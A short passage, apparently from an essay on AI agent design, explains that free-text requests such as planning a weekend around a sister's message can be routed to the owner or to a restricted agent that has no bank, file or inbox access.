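Some requests can't be reduced to fields. If an owner wants a weekend planned around a long message from a sister, an agent has to read the whole message and write about it in free text. That text could go straight to the owner, or to an agent that can look up trains and restaurants but has no access to the bank, the files or other people's inboxes.
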